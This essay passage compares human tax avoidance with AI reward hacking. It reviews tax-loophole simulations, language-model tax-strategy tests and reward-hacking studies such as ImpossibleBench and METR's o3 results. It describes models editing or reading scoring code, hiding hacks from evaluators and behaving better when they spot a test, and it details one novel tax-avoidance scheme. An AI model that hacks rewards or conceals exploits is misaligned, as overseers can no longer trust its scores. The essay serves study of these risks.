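Studies of taxpayers are only indirect evidence about AI systems that exploit flaws in their own objectives. Such a system usually has to find the flaw first, whereas most people who use a tax scheme did not invent it. More direct evidence comes from software that works on tax rules and from tests of how often language models hack their rewards. Both are relevant to the transfer premise, which holds that AI capability resembles the skill of finding exploits.

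### How Russell and Schneier use tax law

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses tax law to argue against trying to control AI with prohibitions. His "loophole principle" holds that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people generally can't write rules that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. Taxpayers keep finding ways around tax law, even though legislatures repeatedly rewrite it. Russell concludes that the best protection against tax avoidance would be taxpayers who want to pay.

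Russell traces the problem to how hard it is to specify objectives completely and correctly. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make them more deferential. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* adds that a capable machine with a fixed objective would probably acquire resources and resist interference to achieve it.

This argument depends only on the claims that written rules have gaps and that actors with an incentive will find them, not on the gradient premise or the skill premise. The tax record supports both claims fairly well. Swedes founded companies to save tax after the 2006 reform made doing so more profitable, and rich Colombians moved more wealth to havens when tax rates rose. But many people who used the gaps had no unusual ability, so the record doesn't show how much intelligence adds to the effect of incentives.

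In an introduction to his essay "The Coming AI Hackers" for Harvard's Belfer Center, the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares the tax code to software, since both consist of rules with inputs and outputs. In this comparison, loopholes are vulnerabilities and avoidance strategies are exploits. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, published on Schneier on Security, he wrote that an AI system that could find new exploits of this kind was science fiction, but "not stupid science fiction".

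He has since become more confident. In Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he argues that models which find hundreds of software flaws should be equally good at finding tax loopholes. He also believes the major investment banks are already trying this in secret, though he offers no evidence. Finding tax loopholes may be harder, however, because a programmer can run a software exploit and see at once whether it works, whereas a taxpayer may wait years for a court to rule on a tax strategy.

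In a post on Schneier on Security, Schneier also distinguishes two dangers. Someone might tell an AI system to search the world's tax codes for profitable loopholes, or a system might exploit rules inadvertently while pursuing some other goal. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* illustrates the inadvertent kind with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its programmer wanted it to avoid objects and rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors, but it found a way to hit things without triggering them. Reward hacking is also of the inadvertent kind, but most tests of AI on tax law measure what systems do when someone asks them to find a loophole.

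### Simulated taxpayers who shift income between years

In one simulation, software agents learned to avoid tax without being instructed to. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small artificial economy in which four agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The agents learn by trial and error to earn as many coins as they can with little labour. Another program, the planner, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the agents receive equal shares of the revenue.

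The agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income. To see why this can pay, suppose the tax rate is 50 percent on the first 100 coins and 20 percent on anything above that. An agent who earns 150 coins a year pays 60 coins in tax each year, or 120 over two years. If it earns 300 coins in one year and nothing in the next, it pays only

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 200 = 90.$$

An agent that earns 40 coins a year gains nothing from the same trick. It pays 40 coins in tax over two years whether it earns 40 and 40 or 80 and 0, because all of its income stays in the first bracket. If the two tax rates were reversed, alternating would raise the richer agent's tax from 90 coins to 120.

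The simulations fit this reasoning. A later version of the work, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reports that high-income agents shifted income between years, but not under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, where rates rise with income. The AI planner instead set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates on incomes between 160 and 510, which only high-income agents could reach.

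In this simulation, an agent's "skill" is only the number of coins it receives for a house, which ranged from 11.3 to 22.2 in the 2020 version. The fact that the agents with the highest "skill" had the highest incomes therefore doesn't support the skill premise. All the agents run on the same neural network, so when one learns a useful trick, the others acquire it too. They behave differently because they observe different things, including their own pay. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the shifting with the best-paid agent and don't report how much the others did it, so their results don't establish whether shifting increased with income. The simulation does show how avoidance could rise with income among agents that are equally good at learning exploits.

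Despite the avoidance, the planner's taxes in the main four-agent economy scored 12 percent higher on a combined measure of equality and productivity than taxes set by a leading formula from economic theory. Gaps in the rules therefore didn't make the taxes useless, at least when the planner could revise them every year and the agents had few ways to avoid them.

### Searching tax law written as code

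Another approach is to translate the law into a form that a computer can search. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) argues that machines could then find legal loopholes before lawyers do, in a similar way to how model checkers find faults in software. Model checkers are programs that test whether software can ever reach a state it shouldn't. Microsoft used one to catch faulty device drivers before they crashed people's computers.

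Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, tried something like this with about a dozen rules of company and tax law. Their program starts with an American company that owns a patent. The company can set up subsidiaries in other countries and license or transfer the patent to them. A licence can cost a subsidiary up to 90 percent of its revenue. A German subsidiary with $300 million in revenue could therefore pay $270 million in royalties, and if German law let it deduct them all, only $30 million would be left to tax there.

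The program tried thousands of corporate structures and ranked those that earned revenue in every country by after-tax profit. The profits fell into distinct steps. Without loopholes in tax law, they should have been nearly equal, because the structures do the same business. The most profitable structures relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch law concerning low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda. The program had rediscovered the "Dutch sandwich", part of an arrangement that multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020.

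This took a fairly simple search and no understanding of tax. However, the researchers already knew about the Dutch sandwich and chose which laws to include, which was probably much of the work. Bhattacharya, in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, also looks for a known scheme. Neither study shows that a program can find an unknown loophole in the full tax code, which nobody has translated into computer code.

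### Language models as tax planners

A 2022 article in Tax Notes proposed Shelter Check, a system that would screen bills, regulations and draft court opinions for tax-saving opportunities before they took effect. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether language models were good enough for this. They wrote out 36 known American tax strategies step by step, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Writing out each strategy took an expert at least nine hours.

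Of the 36 strategies, 21 use the wording of the law to escape a tax entirely, which the researchers call legal cleverness. The others postpone tax or shift income to someone who pays less. The collection leaves out schemes that depend on an inflated valuation, such as the conservation easements. It is therefore closer to a strict measure of skill at finding exploits than most data on what taxpayers do.

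The researchers first asked the models to judge whether strategies were "viable" and whether they were "correct." A viable strategy has a reasonable legal basis, which may protect the taxpayer from penalties, and a correct one would survive in court. The researchers also made a sabotaged version of each strategy by replacing one step so that the strategy could no longer work. An expert would judge all 36 sabotaged versions neither viable nor correct.

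| Model | Original strategies judged viable | Sabotaged strategies judged viable | Sabotaged strategies judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

The researchers rewrote the sabotaged steps until the first three models stopped accepting them, so the zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look. The third column is more informative. All the models accepted some strategies that could not work, and Llama, the only one not trained for extended reasoning, accepted nearly all of them. Llama also did worst at filling in a missing step, which the best models reproduced exactly in slightly more than half of the cases.

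Blair-Stanek and colleagues then gave two models only the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. An expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and to 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few cases, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. Both are well behind the models of late 2026, so these rates probably understate what current models can do.

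One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. It uses a fund that makes two bets, one of which loses exactly what the other gains. Suppose that amount is $100, and the taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund when it closes the losing bet. The taxpayer can then claim a $90 loss. The other investors put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to, say, 10 percent. When the fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year, only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer, who has a net loss of $80 to deduct even though the two bets cancelled out. Congress had restricted this sort of bet, but the strategy gets around the restriction by closing both bets in the same year.

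The expert's full marks meant only that the strategy worked under the legal texts in the prompt, whereas a court could consider all of tax law. In a follow-up article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the same researchers call the strategy "probably a loser in court" and say the taxpayer would probably have to report it to the IRS. The model had found a new way to combine existing rules, which is a large part of how tax lawyers invent schemes, but not a dependable way to avoid tax.

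These tests hold fixed much of what varies among taxpayers. Every model received the same laws, facts and goals, and none had money at stake. Differences in their results therefore measure skill at finding exploits much more closely than the leaks or audits do. More capable models appear to do better, although Llama differs from the other models in several ways besides general capability. This supports the part of the transfer premise that concerns ability, but it doesn't show that a model will look for loopholes when nobody wants it to.

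In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues gave language models targets to optimise in simulated settings governed by real historical regulations, according to the LessWrong post *can we rely on law*. Regulators had since closed many of the loopholes in those regulations. The post reports that the models rediscovered 61.25 percent of these closed loopholes without being prompted to. It highlights Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, so this behaviour evidently doesn't require the most capable systems. The models may have recalled some of the loopholes from their training text, however, and a single rate doesn't show whether better models find more.

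### Reward hacking by more and less capable models

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early study, compared agents of different capability levels trained with flawed rewards in simulated tasks such as traffic control. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but did worse at what the designers wanted. These were small agents that learned a single task from scratch, so the result may not carry over to language models, which have already learned a good deal about what people want.

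Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, ran a cleaner experiment on language models. They altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model can pass these tests only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as a hack. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one version of the tasks, and stronger models generally passed more often than weaker ones. When the researchers hid the tests from the models, hacking fell almost to zero.

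Results from the evaluation organisation METR also suggest that opportunity affects how often a model hacks its score. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 percent) at one set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 percent) at a broader set of software tasks. The same model hacked about 40 times as often on the research tasks, and METR attributes most of this difference to the model being able to read the scoring code in those tasks.

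Newer models sometimes hack less. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025), a report released with the models, compares them with the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. On tests of whether models write code that merely produces the expected answers, Claude Opus 4 did so 67 percent less often on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 69 percent less often. This shows that hacking need not rise from one generation to the next. But Anthropic had worked to reduce this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that capability by itself makes models more honest.

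These findings are compatible if capability mainly determines what a model can exploit, while training and instructions strongly affect whether it does. Comparing two released models can't separate these factors, because all of them change at once. The ImpossibleBench pattern has the same problem, since the stronger models came from different companies with different training methods.

### Stakes and the cost of searching

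The causes of the human gradient suggest what to expect when capability changes but training doesn't. For a taxpayer, the stake is the tax that a scheme would save. For an AI system in training, the closest counterpart is the extra reward it would get from hacking instead of doing the task properly. Suppose a system succeeds honestly with probability $s$, a hack works with probability $h$, overseers catch a working hack with probability $p$, and a caught hack earns nothing. If effort is the same either way, hacking earns more on average when

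$$h(1-p) > s.$$

A weak system might succeed honestly 20 percent of the time and make a hack work 30 percent of the time. If overseers catch a fifth of working hacks, hacking succeeds 24 percent of the time, more often than honest work. A stronger system might succeed honestly 90 percent of the time and make a hack work 95 percent of the time. With the same oversight, hacking succeeds 76 percent of the time, less often than honest work. On a harder task where the stronger system succeeds honestly only 30 percent of the time, hacking is again more likely to succeed.

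Greater capability could therefore reduce hacking on tasks a system has learned to do well and increase it on tasks that are still too hard. In ImpossibleBench, $s$ is zero by design, which may be one reason the hacking rates are so high. Developers who test only difficult or impossible tasks may overestimate how often a model hacks in ordinary use. But developers also tend to give better models harder work, which could keep the incentive to hack roughly constant.

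This comparison with taxpayers doesn't hold for the size of the stake. Someone with 100 times as much income can save 100 times as much tax with the same scheme. An AI system doesn't become richer as it becomes more capable, and many training methods rescale rewards, so multiplying every reward by 100 may change little. Once training ends, a model usually receives no reward, and its behaviour depends on what it learned.

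The fixed cost of concealment corresponds to the effort of searching for an exploit. In the tax models, rich people have the same ability as everyone else but can more easily justify the fee. More capable AI systems, by contrast, should need less effort to find the same exploit. This suggests that exploitation would rise with capability even if the reward stayed the same.

Search can also be cheap for models of modest ability. In the Shelter Check experiment, o1-preview produced a fully working strategy for 31 percent of the prompts. If each attempt at a problem had an independent 31 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts would work is

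$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

The real figure would be lower, because some problems are harder than others, so a model that fails once is likely to fail again on the same problem. Someone also has to recognise which attempt works. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked the models to grade complete strategies, their grades agreed only loosely with the expert's, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48 for the reasoning models (1 is perfect agreement).

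Reward hacking doesn't have this difficulty during training, because a hack that works raises the score immediately. The model may also reuse the hack on later tasks, and every copy of the model inherits it. Taxpayers learn methods from relatives and colleagues, and even in Ecuadorian firms where someone already claimed the deduction, most eligible employees didn't claim it. Exploits could spread much more completely among copies of an AI system, however capable the system is.

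### Opportunity and outside help

Taxpayers' opportunities to evade come mostly from income that nobody else reports. An AI system's opportunities are the parts of a task that nobody checks, or the parts of the checking process that it can read or change. The METR and ImpossibleBench results suggest that these opportunities matter a great deal, as third-party reporting does for evasion in Denmark.

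More capable systems will probably have more opportunities to hack, because people give them longer tasks, wider access and less supervision. Hacking could then rise with capability, much as errors on Danish tax returns rise with wealth because more of the rich are self-employed. A study that gave weak and strong models the same access might find that they hack equally often, even if strong models hack more in practice.

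But a capable system may also create opportunities for itself. An employee can't easily stop an employer from reporting a salary, but a system that writes code might find a way to edit the program that scores it. Developers can prevent some of this by hiding the tests or making them read-only. The tax data provide little evidence on whether more capable systems could get around such measures.

Paid tax advice corresponds to the tools and other AI agents that an AI system can use. Rich households have better advisers partly because they can pay for them, but an AI system's tools depend on what its developer or user provides. A weak model with a program for searching the tax code might find more loopholes than a strong model without one. An evaluator could treat a model and its tools as one actor, like a household and its advisers, but would need to vary them separately to learn how much each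 contributes to finding loopholes.

More capable systems may also make better use of help, as better-off households may have done with the chatbot in the property tax experiment by Holz and colleagues. If so, a more capable model would engage in more exploitation than a less capable one, even with the same tools.

Human advisers and banks turn some clients away. Cooperating agents may be copies of one model, with the same tendencies and no separate reputations to protect, so they would probably refuse less often. Developers could assign one agent to monitor the others, which would restore some independence as long as the monitor doesn't share their weaknesses.

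### Hacks that nobody detects

Random audits miss much of the evasion at the top, and evaluations of AI systems could miss reward hacking for similar reasons. Suppose a weaker model hacks 10 percent of its tasks and evaluators catch 80 percent of these hacks, while a stronger model hacks 15 percent and evaluators catch 30 percent. The measured rates would be

$$0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.08 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.045.$$

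The stronger model would appear to hack about half as often as the weaker one, even though it hacks more. A reported decline in hacking between model generations can therefore mean better behaviour, better concealment, or both.

Tax researchers could check the auditors' work against lists of people who had disclosed hidden accounts. AI researchers can make a similar check with tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, because any pass must be a hack, even if an evaluator would have missed it. Anthropic's tests included such tasks, so the decline in hacking is harder to explain by concealment alone. But a capable model might recognise an impossible task as a test and behave better than usual, as a taxpayer might in a year when an audit is certain.

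Developers are better placed than tax authorities in one respect. The IRS can't rerun a taxpayer's year with different reporting rules, but developers can run the same model thousands of times, record every action, and plant flaws to see whether it exploits them. They can also plant hacks in the records and measure how many their monitors catch. This would let them estimate directly the detection rate that tax authorities have to infer from differences between auditors, although planted hacks might be easier to spot than ones a capable model devises.

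A taxpayer usually decides whether to evade, and the thought of a penalty may deter them. But training adjusts a model towards whatever scored well, so a hack can become common without the model planning it. Penalising the hacks that overseers catch therefore favours all other behaviour, including both honest work and well-hidden hacks. Models that can reason about how they are scored may also hack deliberately, so the two processes can occur together.

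### If AI makes tax expertise cheap

AI may soon allow a better test of the skill premise among taxpayers themselves. If rich people avoid more tax because they or their advisers know more, then cheap and competent AI advice should help everyone else catch up. Fratrič and colleagues ask whether AI can make tax planning broadly available. Under the other explanations for the gradient, such advice would have different effects.

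| Explanation for the gradient | Expected effect of cheap AI tax advice |
|---|---|
| Skill or knowledge | Avoidance rises most among people who know least about tax, and the gradient flattens |
| Fixed cost of advice | New users come mainly from just below the income at which advice used to pay |
| Opportunity | Business owners avoid more at every income level, but wage earners change little |
| Supply of concealment | Little changes for schemes that need a bank or trustee willing to take small clients |

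A flatter gradient would not by itself prove that skill had caused it. In the earlier example, a $50,000 concealment fee was worth paying only on incomes above $5 million. If AI reduced the fee to $5,000, the threshold would fall to $500,000, and the gradient would flatten between those two incomes even though everyone in the example has the same ability.

To tell the two apart, researchers could compare people with the same income and the same kind of business but different knowledge of tax. In Sweden, people with a business degree had nearly twice the odds of owning a company used to lower its owner's tax. Good AI advice should narrow the gap between people with and without the degree if it reflects knowledge, but the gap should remain or even widen if the degree mainly attracts people who are keen to save tax.

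People would also have to follow the advice. In *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, Swider ran an experiment in which a representative sample of American taxpayers made reporting decisions as if they were preparing their own returns. Some got advice from an AI system, some from a certified public accountant (CPA), and a control group got none. The advice was either conservative or aggressive, where aggressive advice resolved an ambiguity in the law in the way that lowered the tax.

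People who received aggressive advice from the AI reported more aggressively than those without advice, and people who received conservative advice reported more conservatively. Participants were more likely to follow the AI's advice when it was aggressive, but they relied on the AI less than on the CPA because they thought the CPA had more expertise and was more committed to lowering their tax. Cheap AI advice could therefore change tax returns, though probably by less than the same advice from an accountant. The decisions were hypothetical, and the experiment did not test whether people with lower incomes respond more.

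The property tax experiment offered real help, and better-off households benefited more from it. This goes against a simple version of the skill account, but a property tax appeal is much simpler than setting up a partnership or a trust.

A stronger test would offer good AI tax advice to a random selection of people at every income level and follow their returns for several years. It would also record what kind of income they have and how much tax they could save. Without random assignment, the gradient could flatten because governments closed loopholes at the top, perhaps using AI, and not because of the advice. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have already shared all 36 of their strategies with IRS researchers, but have kept 31 from the public so that taxpayers can't use them. Rich people may also buy better AI systems, which would keep expertise unequal.

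Data on tax avoidance may become harder to collect. Much of what we know about who uses aggressive schemes in the United States comes from rules that make participants disclose them. *Indicator deep dive* (Michel 2026), written for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, reports that mandatory disclosure of avoidance schemes is declining while AI creates new problems for tax transparency. In many countries, the duty to report falls mainly on the adviser who promotes a scheme. Someone who gets a scheme from a chatbot may have no such adviser, so the number of reported schemes could fall even as more people use them.
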